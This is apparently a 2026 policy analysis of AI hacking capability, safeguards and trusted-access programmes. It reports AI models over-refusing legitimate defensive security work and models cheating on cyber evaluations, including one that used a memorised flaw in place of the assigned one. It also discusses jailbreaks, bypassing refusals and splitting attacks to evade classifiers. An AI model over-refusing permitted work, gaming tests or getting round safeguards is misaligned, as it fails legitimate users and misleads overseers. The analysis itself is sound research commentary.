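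The agencies urged organisations to install patches faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, deal with unsupported software, make logins more secure and rehearse for a breach. Schneier (2026), in *Essays*, called the statement "more measured" than the headlines about it and considered its advice mostly standard. The agencies took no position on who should have access to the models. Their warning fits the view that restriction can't last, but a short timeline is also a reason to slow attackers while organisations follow the advice.

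### What a delay is worth

Delaying attackers is worthwhile if defenders use the time well. UK AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" for this reason. Schneier wrote in June that a delay "might be useful" if the world used it to agree on what to do about AI, but he saw no institution that could organise this. Patching doesn't require a global agreement, since a software company can fix its own product and a hospital can install the update.

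How much patching gets done in a given delay depends on a few assumptions. Count each flaw on each machine as one opening for an attacker, and suppose that defenders know about all of them on the first day and close half of the remaining ones every 60 days. These numbers are invented too. The share still open is then

share left = (1/2)^(days ÷ 60)

If the number of openings halves every 60 days, 12.5% are left after 180 days and about 1.6% after 360 days. On these assumptions, a six-month delay removes most of the danger and a year's delay removes nearly all of it.

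Now suppose that a fifth of the openings are on systems that nobody can ever patch, perhaps because the manufacturer has gone out of business. Only the other four-fifths shrink:

share left = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)^(days ÷ 60)

This gives 30% after 180 days and about 21% after 360. The second six months now achieve much less than the first, and no delay, however long, will get the figure below 20%. Changing the other assumptions makes an even bigger difference:

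| Invented assumptions | Left after 180 days | Left after 360 days |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders close half every 60 days | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| The same, but a fifth are unpatchable | 30% | 21% |
| A fifth are unpatchable, and closing half of the rest takes 180 days | 60% | 40% |
| Half every 60 days, a fifth unpatchable, and defenders find only half of all the flaws | 65% | 61% |

The value of a delay therefore depends mostly on how many flaws defenders find and how quickly they install patches. The little evidence available suggests that 60 days is optimistic for volunteer projects. By 22 May, maintainers working at that rate would have patched about 40% of the flaws reported to them on Glasswing's first day. In Anthropic's open-source scan, they had patched about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. The comparison is rough because many of those reports must have been recent, but it also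 leaves out the time owners take to install a patch.

The pace may also fall as vulnerability reports accumulate. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a wave of critical disclosures that became known as "Black October", and expected growth in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. He cited reports of strain on emergency response teams, but took this as a sign that the system was working.

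Unpatchable systems are also a problem. Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, pointed out that many systems can't be patched and many others never are. The Five Eyes agencies called unsupported systems "easy targets".

Defenders' searches for flaws also miss some software. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier, 2026), Schneier and David Lie called it sensible to give the largest software vendors early access so that they could patch first. But Schneier and Lie worried about medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software, which Mythos Preview would probably analyze less well and which few of the first partners made. An attacker who knew one of these fields could supply the expertise the model lacked. Delaying attackers does almost nothing to protect such software if nobody uses the time to look for its flaws.

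The example also leaves out new flaws, which arrive with every release, and the help that a published patch gives to anyone writing an exploit. It doesn't measure how many attacks the patches prevent. If a gang can handle only 50 victims a year, it may still find 50 after patching cuts the number of vulnerable machines from 10,000 to 3,000. The owners of the 7,000 patched machines are safer, but total attacks fall only if the gang runs short of worthwhile targets or wanted one particular victim who has patched.

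Even so, Schneier's own forecast suggests that a delay has some value. In his May essay, he expected the short term to be more dangerous because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them. In the long run, he expected defenders to have the advantage, as AI learns to write safer software and fixes flaws as a routine part of development. If he is right, keeping the best models from attackers for a few months would help most now, before those practices have spread.

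## The case that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers

Defenders benefit from a delay only if they can work quickly while it lasts, and safeguards slow them down too. Much defensive work involves the same material as an attack, such as malicious programs, working exploits and stolen passwords. Critics of restriction argue that honest security workers keep facing refusals while criminals switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

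### The safety penalty

Critics often cite Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026, after AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into its systems. The investigators had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first tried commercial frontier models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

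*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, builds a general argument on this case. The safety penalty is the time and effort that defenders lose when safeguards hinder legitimate work. If a model won't explain an exploit or unscramble a malicious program, an analyst has to do it by hand, perhaps while the intruder is still inside the network. Attackers can avoid the penalty by choosing a model that seldom refuses or by removing the refusals from an open-weight one. Bianco thinks the penalty was acceptable when frontier models were far ahead of open-weight ones. Since then, he argues, open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the safeguards on frontier models have become stricter.

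He advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback model that won't refuse. He calls the goal "operational sovereignty", meaning that a team has the final say over what its own AI is allowed to do. Hugging Face also advised defenders to have a model ready that they can run themselves, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

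Bianco's argument that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers holds only if defenders find it harder to switch to open-weight models. If those models are nearly as good as frontier models, defenders who are refused can use them too, and lose little beyond the effort of switching. If they are much worse, defenders lose a lot, but so do the attackers who have to rely on them. Bianco gives a good reason to think many defenders do find it harder to switch, which is that most organisations lack the expertise of Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open-weight models. A hospital or bank may also have rules against running a Chinese model on its network.

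Defenders can prepare for this, though. In September, TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reported that refusals were pushing security companies to build products on several models and to host open-weight ones themselves. Their customers may get a fallback without setting one up.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders would gain more than attackers from the same model because there are far more of them, they have more computing power, and they can check their software before releasing it. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so a better model helps them less. Saxe would therefore make frontier hacking ability widely available on hosted models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He expects attackers to avoid those models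 mostly because of the monitoring.

If he is right, blocking requests on a hosted model mainly affects defenders. But refusals may also be one reason attackers stay away, and ending them might bring attackers back. Researchers quoted in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) listed restricted access among the barriers that had kept criminals from adopting AI, along with high costs and little need to change tactics. They thought all these barriers were starting to fall.

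### How often models refuse legitimate work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests that students typed while defending live computer systems in an American college competition. All the work was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6%.

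The models often refused to help with important tasks, including 43.8% of requests about hardening (making a system's settings more secure) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but they refused none about analysing logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others.

The models refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, and 13.7% of the same requests when the researchers removed the mention and asked again. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as a sign of a jailbreak, since attackers make them too.

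All three models date from 2024, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often Fable 5 or Astra refuses. The rates are also probably too high, because the researchers counted refusals with software that also counted vague advice. In a sample of 200 responses, the software marked half as refusals, while human readers marked 35%.

The evidence on Fable 5 consists mostly of complaints. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security team, said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". According to AIChief, Matt Suiche, who works at a security startup, found that just asking for secure code got him a weaker model, though he considered this understandable so early on. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents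 a unique threat* reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter calling the safeguards oversensitive compared with those on other frontier models.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that a new classifier would flag more routine coding and debugging.

Safeguards against hacking can also hinder people who aren't doing security work. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long and varied tasks, and flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". It also reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the company's tasks, most of them science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology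 and cybersecurity questions.

These numbers help explain how Anthropic could report no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions while security workers complained of constant refusals. Most users never ask about security, so a classifier could block nearly every security question and still leave most sessions alone.

Users lose less when another model takes over a blocked request than when the request is refused. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks that it completed on its own, compared with 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over. The two sets of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the gap is a rough measure of what users lost. But customers who reach the model through their own software get a refusal unless they have turned the fallback on, and an automated defensive system may be unable to rephrase its request.

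### Why false alarms outnumber hits

Even an accurate classifier will block mostly honest people if few of its users are criminals. Imagine 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. (All the figures in this example are made up.) A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will block:

malicious requests: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

legitimate requests: 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

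That is about 50 legitimate requests for each malicious one. The ratio depends on how rare misuse is and how the developer sets the classifier:

| Malicious requests per million | Malicious requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Legitimate requests blocked per malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 5% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 5% | 5 |

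A developer who moves from the 90% setting to the first one stops 90 more malicious requests but blocks 39,960 more legitimate ones. That is 444 legitimate requests blocked for each extra malicious one stopped, far more than the average of 50. The last few percentage points of strictness block the most legitimate requests per malicious one stopped, unless the developer can build a classifier that tells the two apart better, as in the third row.

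The classifier may still do more good than harm, because a successful attack may do much more damage than a refusal. Suppose each wrongly blocked request wastes $20 of somebody's time. Fifty of them cost $1,000, so the classifier is worthwhile if blocking one malicious request prevents more than $1,000 of damage on average. If nine out of ten blocked attackers get the same help elsewhere, the damage at stake in each malicious request has to exceed $10,000 on average. A refusal during a live break-in may cost a defender far more than $20.

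### Irregular's framework for deciding what to refuse

Classifiers will make fewer mistakes if their developers have a clear idea of which requests to block. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to decide this in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK's AI Security Institute paid for part of the research.

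They start from a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and delete the records of the search. Three frontier models refused one version of this request but carried out another that asked for the same actions with a different introduction. An attacker can easily change the introduction, so the framework ignores what users say about their purpose. Security experts instead rate what the request would achieve:

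| Parameter | What it measures | Rating of the password search |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user is an attacker | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the model would supply | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Limited |
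| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for it | Low |

A model helps an attacker most when it does a large share of a harmful attack that the attacker lacks the expertise to carry out alone. Its value to defenders depends on how much each answer helps and how many honest people need it. Help with technically complex work matters to both sides, since a small hospital without security experts may need it as much as a novice criminal does.

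The developer then chooses where to draw the line. The strictest policy that Linder and colleagues illustrate allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it would refuse the password search. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges that a policy this strict would probably block many useful defensive requests.

The ratings can separate requests that look alike. For example, one request asks how to make a program start automatically on a Windows computer, and another asks how to do the same on a Cisco Meraki network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, puts both requests in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as low-risk and quite common among honest users. They rated the Cisco request as riskier, less common and much more demanding, so a policy could refuse it and still allow the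 Windows request.

The experts sometimes disagreed, however, and Linder and colleagues call the ratings of legitimate frequency "highly subjective". A developer would need software to rate millions of requests, and the software would make its own mistakes. The framework also rates each request separately, so an attacker could split an attack into parts that look harmless.

Campbell and colleagues want models to consider authorisation, whereas Linder and colleagues ignore anything the user says about it. These positions are compatible if someone checks the authorisation outside the conversation. Linder and colleagues suggest extending their framework with tiers of access for verified users, and the companies' trusted-access programmes already work this way.

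### Who gets left out of trusted access

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw he could fix by changing one line, but then the safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption, he would have had to show an identity document and wait several working days, with no guarantee of approval. That is a small burden for a large company, which can apply once for a whole team, but it is hard to justify for a one-line fix. Independent researchers also can't use Anthropic's Red Team Access, which, unlike OpenAI's Daybreak Red, is closed to individuals.

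techtipsy also objected that members lose any exemption from data retention. Anthropic has made an exception for some organisations that were already exempt, but a small firm that has promised its clients never to let outsiders store their data may have to stay out. The same concern has put off organisations that had no interest in hacking. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept its private questions for 30 days, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

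Foreign organisations' access depends on the American government as well as the developer. After Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June, it first let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, while foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, argued in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that this could hurt the United States too, because American banks are connected to foreign ones and attackers can get in through a weaker partner. A 2026 RUSI publication is titled *AI cyber tools’ exploding costs and guardrails leave European companies ‘bewildered’*.

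Some critics object to AI companies choosing who gets access, even when the companies choose well. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue wrote that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether a hospital can test its own network with the best tools, and they profit from selling those tools. Sellers of explosives also turn customers away, but they do so under rules that a legislature wrote.

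Admission also doesn't show that a member will use the model safely. An opinion piece in TechRadar points out that contractors and support staff may be able to access a system that is officially restricted.

### What trusted access gives back

Anthropic replies that it blocks the tasks that help attackers most. When it brought back Fable 5 in July, it published a list of what the classifiers should block. The list includes writing ransomware and hiding malware from antivirus software, which the company thinks help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic also blocks authorised break-in tests and exploit development, although it accepts that these are everyday work for security professionals. It says it will keep blocking them until it can better limit access to "known good actors".

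The classifiers are supposed to allow log analysis, incident response and reverse engineering of malware. If they did so reliably, defenders could still use the models for much of their routine work without trusted access. But in the same month, the safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators as they analysed logs in response to an incident. In that case, the problem was more the classifiers' failure to follow Anthropic's policy on what to block than the policy itself.

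Trusted access can make up for such failures, provided the defender joins before an emergency. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI announced that it had admitted the company to its programme. That may help in a future incident, but the investigators had already turned to GLM-5.2 for this one.

How much ability a member regains also depends on their tier. In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, the version of GPT-5.6 for approved defenders completed barely more of them than the public version, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber completed most. Tiered access can restore most of the lost use for people in the top tiers, but those in the lower tiers may still be unable to do advanced work. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by AsiaOne, thought companies should change how they allocate access rather than remove the safeguards. This seems right for verified defenders,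 but it does little for people who can't or won't apply.

### Measuring who loses more

Refusal rates alone can't show whether restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, because a refusal may delay a defender by a few seconds or a whole weekend. Developers could learn more by running the public model's classifiers on requests from trusted-access members and recording what they would have blocked, without actually blocking it. Nearly all of those blocks would be false alarms, since the developer has already verified the users. The developer could then ask members how long the same work would have taken without the model.

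Attackers' losses from restrictions are harder to measure, because a blocked attacker can disappear from the developer's view. Police who seize a gang's computers might find out whether its members gave up, lost time or switched to another model.

The UK trial of AI-assisted attacks gave models only to attackers. An experiment could measure how restrictions affect both sides by having teams defend copies of the same network while others tried to break in. In half of the contests, both sides would have the unguarded frontier model. In the other half, defenders would have the guarded model and their usual fallback, while attackers could choose between the guarded model and the best open-weight one. If attackers succeeded more often in the restricted contests, restrictions would have hurt defenders more than attackers. Developers could also admit some trusted-access applicants in random order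 and compare how quickly admitted and waiting applicants patched their systems.

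## How much hacking ability the safeguards withhold

All three views of restriction depend on how much hacking ability the safeguards keep from the public. Anthropic's June release offers an unusually clean way to measure this, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. If both took the same hacking test, any gap between their scores larger than chance would come from the safeguards.

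A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models gives hacking scores for Mythos 5 but none for Fable 5. Anthropic's reason is that Fable 5's classifiers fired consistently in every hacking test it ran, and the weaker Opus 4.8 then takes over. It therefore treats Opus 4.8's scores as Fable 5's. On that assumption,

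ability withheld = Mythos 5's score − Opus 4.8's score

These tests may understate how much hacking ability the safeguards withhold from an ordinary user. The public version of Opus 4.8 has some cyber safeguards of its own, and Anthropic switched them off for at least some of the tests.

### Four tests, from crashes to working exploits

CyberGym is the easiest of the four main tests. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the model gets a rough description of a known flaw in an open-source program and must write an input that triggers it. Mythos 5 triggered the right flaw on the first attempt in 83.8% of tasks, Mythos Preview in 83.1% and Opus 4.8 in 78.1%.

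The OSS-Fuzz test gives the model no description of the flaw. Anthropic built it from a Google project of the same name, which looks for crashes in open-source software by feeding it unexpected input. The model starts from one of about 830 places where a fully patched program takes in outside data, and has to find a flaw there and get as far as it can towards an exploit. A memory crash scores 0.2, and gaining the ability to write to the program's memory scores 0.4. Higher scores require more precise control over what the model writes and where, and the top score of 1.0 means that it has taken control of which instructions the program runs.

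The Firefox 147 test measures whether a model can exploit bugs, not whether it can find them. Anthropic gives the model crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found in the browser, sorted into 50 categories, and runs five attempts on each category. The model has to work out which crashes are useful and turn one into an exploit that copies a secret to another folder, which JavaScript can't normally do. It gets half a point for gaining control of a register, a small slot where the processor keeps a value it is using. Anthropic runs only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally separates it from the rest of the computer, so even an exploit that earns a full score is not a complete attack on a Firefox user.

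ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and keeps more of the defences on. The model receives the faulty version and the patch, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. Each flaw has 16 "flags" to capture, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 ten times on each flaw, and in half of those runs the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early.

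Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a public model from the summer of 2026, adds the number of complete exploits on ExploitBench:

| Test and measure | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 ÷ Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: described flaw reproduced | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% | 1.1 |
| OSS-Fuzz: any crash | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% | 1.3 |
| OSS-Fuzz: grade of 0.4 or more | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 1.8 |
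| ExploitBench: flags captured | 78% | 69% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% | 10 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 132 of 410 runs | not given | 2 of 410 runs | 66 |

Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 card that Opus 4.8 had scored on 38.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, but the June card gives 61.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so 38.5% is probably the share of targets on which it scored nothing.

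### The gap is widest at the end of an exploit

Opus 4.8 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a flaw from a description. It is clearly worse at finding new flaws and is almost unable to complete a V8 exploit.

The percentage of flags captured understates the gap between the models. Opus 4.8 scored 40% to Mythos 5's 78%, but almost all of its flags came from the earlier stages, and an attacker needs a complete exploit to break in. On V8, Mythos 5 produced a complete exploit about once in every 3 runs and Opus 4.8 once in 205. If each run costs the same, having to use Opus 4.8 makes an exploit 66 times as expensive on V8 and 10 times as expensive on Firefox. The V8 multiple is very rough because it rests on two successes, and Opus 4.8 may be unable to exploit some of the flaws at any price.

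The Firefox results also show that Opus 4.8 often gets stuck after gaining control of a register. It got at least that far in 172 of its 250 attempts but completed an exploit in only 22. Mythos 5 gained at least register control in 225 attempts and completed an exploit in 221.

The Firefox scores may overstate the models' general skill, though. *Firefox 147*, a page of notes on Anthropic's April system card, reports that when Anthropic left out the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview still had at least partial success in 85.2% of attempts but completed an exploit in only 4.4%. Most of its complete exploits had therefore depended on those two bugs. Anthropic's later cards don't include this breakdown, so Mythos 5's 88.4% may also come mostly from those two. ExploitBench is better evidence of general skill, because Mythos 5 ran its own code on more than half of the 41 flaws.

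The CyberGym scores, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 78.1% for Opus 4.8, understate the gap between the two models. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the task descriptions are too vague, and it suspects that the best models are already close to the highest score the test allows. If we leave out that 5%, Mythos 5 failed on about 12% of the remaining tasks and Opus 4.8 on about 18%, so Mythos 5 had about a third fewer failures. That difference is still far smaller than the difference in complete exploits.

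### Does Fable 5 add nothing to Opus 4.8?

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives its users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. Its most specific evidence is that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs (99.3%). Mythos 5 also had 410 runs, so Anthropic may have tried the classifiers on those runs without letting them block anything.

If all three missed runs ended in a working exploit, and the flag always came before the exploit was finished in the other 407, Fable 5 would have completed three exploits without interruption, against Opus 4.8's two. The misses are too few to make much difference on this test.

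The timing of the flag is a bigger problem for Anthropic's claim. The flag came after 27 turns on average, and until then the user would have had Mythos 5's full ability. The model may have spent those turns reading code, or it may have planned the whole exploit. When Opus 4.8 takes over, it presumably sees the conversation so far and can build on that work, so the two models together could do better than Opus 4.8 alone.

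The Firefox results give some reason to expect a small effect. Opus 4.8 often starts well but fails to finish, so it needs help least at the start. But Anthropic could settle the question by running Fable 5 on ExploitBench with the fallback working normally and publishing the score.

The 99.3% also comes from runs in which nobody was trying to get past the safeguards. ExploitBench's prompts are open requests for an exploit, which are easy for the classifiers to detect. An attacker with a jailbreak that worked from start to finish could use all of Mythos 5's ability, so the safeguards withhold the difference in ability between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 only as long as they work.

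Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, makes the same claim about Fable 5.1. The claim was harder to defend by then, because Fable 5.1's safeguards allow any user to look for flaws in source code. They still block searching for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers because attackers often don't have the source code. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 caused a crash on 78.7% of targets, 17 percentage points more than Opus 4.8. Somebody who asks Fable 5.1 only to find flaws in source code should get much of that advantage. Anthropic's claim is plausible for exploit development, but for finding flaws in source code it could be true only if the classifiers blocked work that Anthropic means to allow.

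### Attacks on simulated networks

An attacker who has a working exploit still has to get from one machine to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

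In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

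With only ten attempts each, a gap as large as 3 against 6 would occur by chance in more than a third of such comparisons, even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. However, AISI has other evidence that the later version was better. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range and never finished it.

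How far a model gets in an attack can also depend on how many tokens the attacker can pay for. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. AISI's chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, shows that older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, while the newest ones improved rapidly after the first million tokens. Paying for more tokens would therefore help an attacker more with a new model than with an old one.

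Before Mythos 5 was released, AISI had it attempt The Last Ones, and it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as the later Mythos Preview. Opus 5 then succeeded in 8 of 10. So on this range, a model that Anthropic went on to sell to the public, with safeguards, did at least as well as the restricted ones. The results AISI shared with Anthropic include no score for Opus 4.8 on The Last Ones, so we can't do the subtraction that is possible for the other tests.

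The ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts inside the network with a goal, so it doesn't have to choose a victim or break in. Nobody is defending the network, and although the system records suspicious activity, nobody acts on the alerts. A real attack needs more:

chance of success = chance of getting in × chance of taking over the network × chance that nobody stops the attack

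The Last Ones measures only how often a model takes over a network once it is inside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker gets into 5% of the networks it tries and that defenders miss half of those intrusions. A model that takes over 60% of the networks it enters would succeed in 1.5% of attempts, and one that takes over 30% would succeed in 0.75%. The better model would still succeed twice as often, but both rates are far below the scores on the range.

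AISI has since built a harder range, Doing Life. Every machine runs antivirus software, outdated network protocols are switched off, and traffic is signed so that attackers can't tamper with it. No model had completed the range by the time AISI tested Opus 5. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview had reached step 21 of 23, and Opus 5 reached step 22, though it completed fewer steps on average. These basic precautions seem to have slowed the models more than stopped them. Like the other ranges, Doing Life has no human defenders, and AISI concludes only that models of this level can attack small, weakly protected company networks once they are inside.

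### Seven months ahead of the trend

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on an index of about fifteen cyber tests, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The estimate applies to the version that Anthropic gave to Glasswing's members. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

If the trend had continued, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 reached that level near the start of the range, capturing 70% of the flags in the summer, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview.

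On ExploitBench, a harder test than most, GPT-5.5 captured 34% of the flags, about half as many as Mythos Preview. Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains this partly by some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks has the same problem. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in the set every time, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them.

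Epoch AI could not say how far ahead Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because the best models already scored close to the maximum on every test it knew of for finding them in source code. It relied partly on reports from companies that used the model. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

The model's poor result on curl is weaker evidence than it may seem. The library's developers had presumably fixed what earlier AI tools found, so Mythos Preview could find only flaws that all of those tools had missed. Even a much better model would look unimpressive if few flaws were left. On less thoroughly searched software, it might have found far more flaws than the earlier tools, or the same flaws for less money.

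Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test comes closer to a fair comparison because each model starts from the same places in the same programs. Mythos Preview caused a crash on 76.7% of targets and Opus 4.8 on 61.5%, a much smaller lead than the one in complete exploits. The next public model soon closed this gap in crash rates.

### The models of autumn 2026

By September, Anthropic had a stronger restricted model, Mythos 5.1, and a much stronger public one, Opus 5. It had also dropped CyberGym because the scores were too close to the maximum. These are its results with safeguards switched off:

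| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: any crash | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top grade | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |

The Mythos models no longer lead in discovery. Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as either of them on this test, and Anthropic lets any user search source code with it. The lead in exploit development remains, but its size depends on which public model is used for comparison. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, the user still gets Opus 4.8, which completed 2 exploits on ExploitBench instead of 222. That gap has grown since June. The gap is smaller for Opus 5, which completed 99.

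But a member of the public can't simply use Opus 5's 99 exploits either, because its classifiers are meant to block nearly the same harmful requests as Fable 5's. In June, most of the hacking ability that the safeguards withheld was in the Mythos-class model. By September, Anthropic was also relying on classifiers to withhold a good deal of exploit-writing ability in its ordinary flagship model. An attacker who got past Opus 5's safeguards would gain much more than one who got past Opus 4.8's.

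Mythos 5 also keeps an advantage in longer operations. In CyScenarioBench, a test by Irregular, models plan and carry out multi-stage attacks on networks with monitoring that responds to them. When Anthropic ran nine of the test's scenarios, Mythos 5 succeeded in 47.0% of attempts, Opus 5 in 33.7% and Opus 4.8 in 24.4%.

Some of these tests are easier to game than others. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. ExploitBench makes cheating harder by replaying each exploit with the memory arranged differently, so a model can't simply hard-code an address it has seen. Mythos 5.1 also beat Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, where Anthropic had each model judge whether its own exploits used the intended flaw.

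OpenAI's figures are less useful for measuring the effect of safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which measures progress between models. The results OpenAI published in the week of the release "reflect capabilities with Daybreak Blue access", and OpenAI gave no matching scores for the public configuration.

We also can't compare Astra's 100% on ExploitBench directly with the Mythos scores. OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw, compared with Anthropic's three, and gives full marks if any of the five succeeds. OpenAI also describes a case in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different V8 flaw, from a later year, that it had memorized.

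Other tests leave little doubt that Astra is far ahead of Sol. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems, while Sol succeeded on one. Nearly all the challenges involved previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser, with up to 64 helper agents and no hints from people. It built a working attack in 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

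Irregular tested Astra independently on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Across all its tests, Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser result unless the two companies define "hardened" differently or the helper agents account for the difference.

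Irregular also tested how well the models could avoid detection. Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, so a large improvement in finding and exploiting flaws brought almost no improvement in staying hidden. Avoiding detection matters most on networks with active defenders, which AISI's ranges leave out.

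## How the safeguards work and how well they hold in tests

Anthropic has published the main parts of Fable 5's safeguard design, and both its staff and outsiders have tried to break the safeguards.

### What happens to a request

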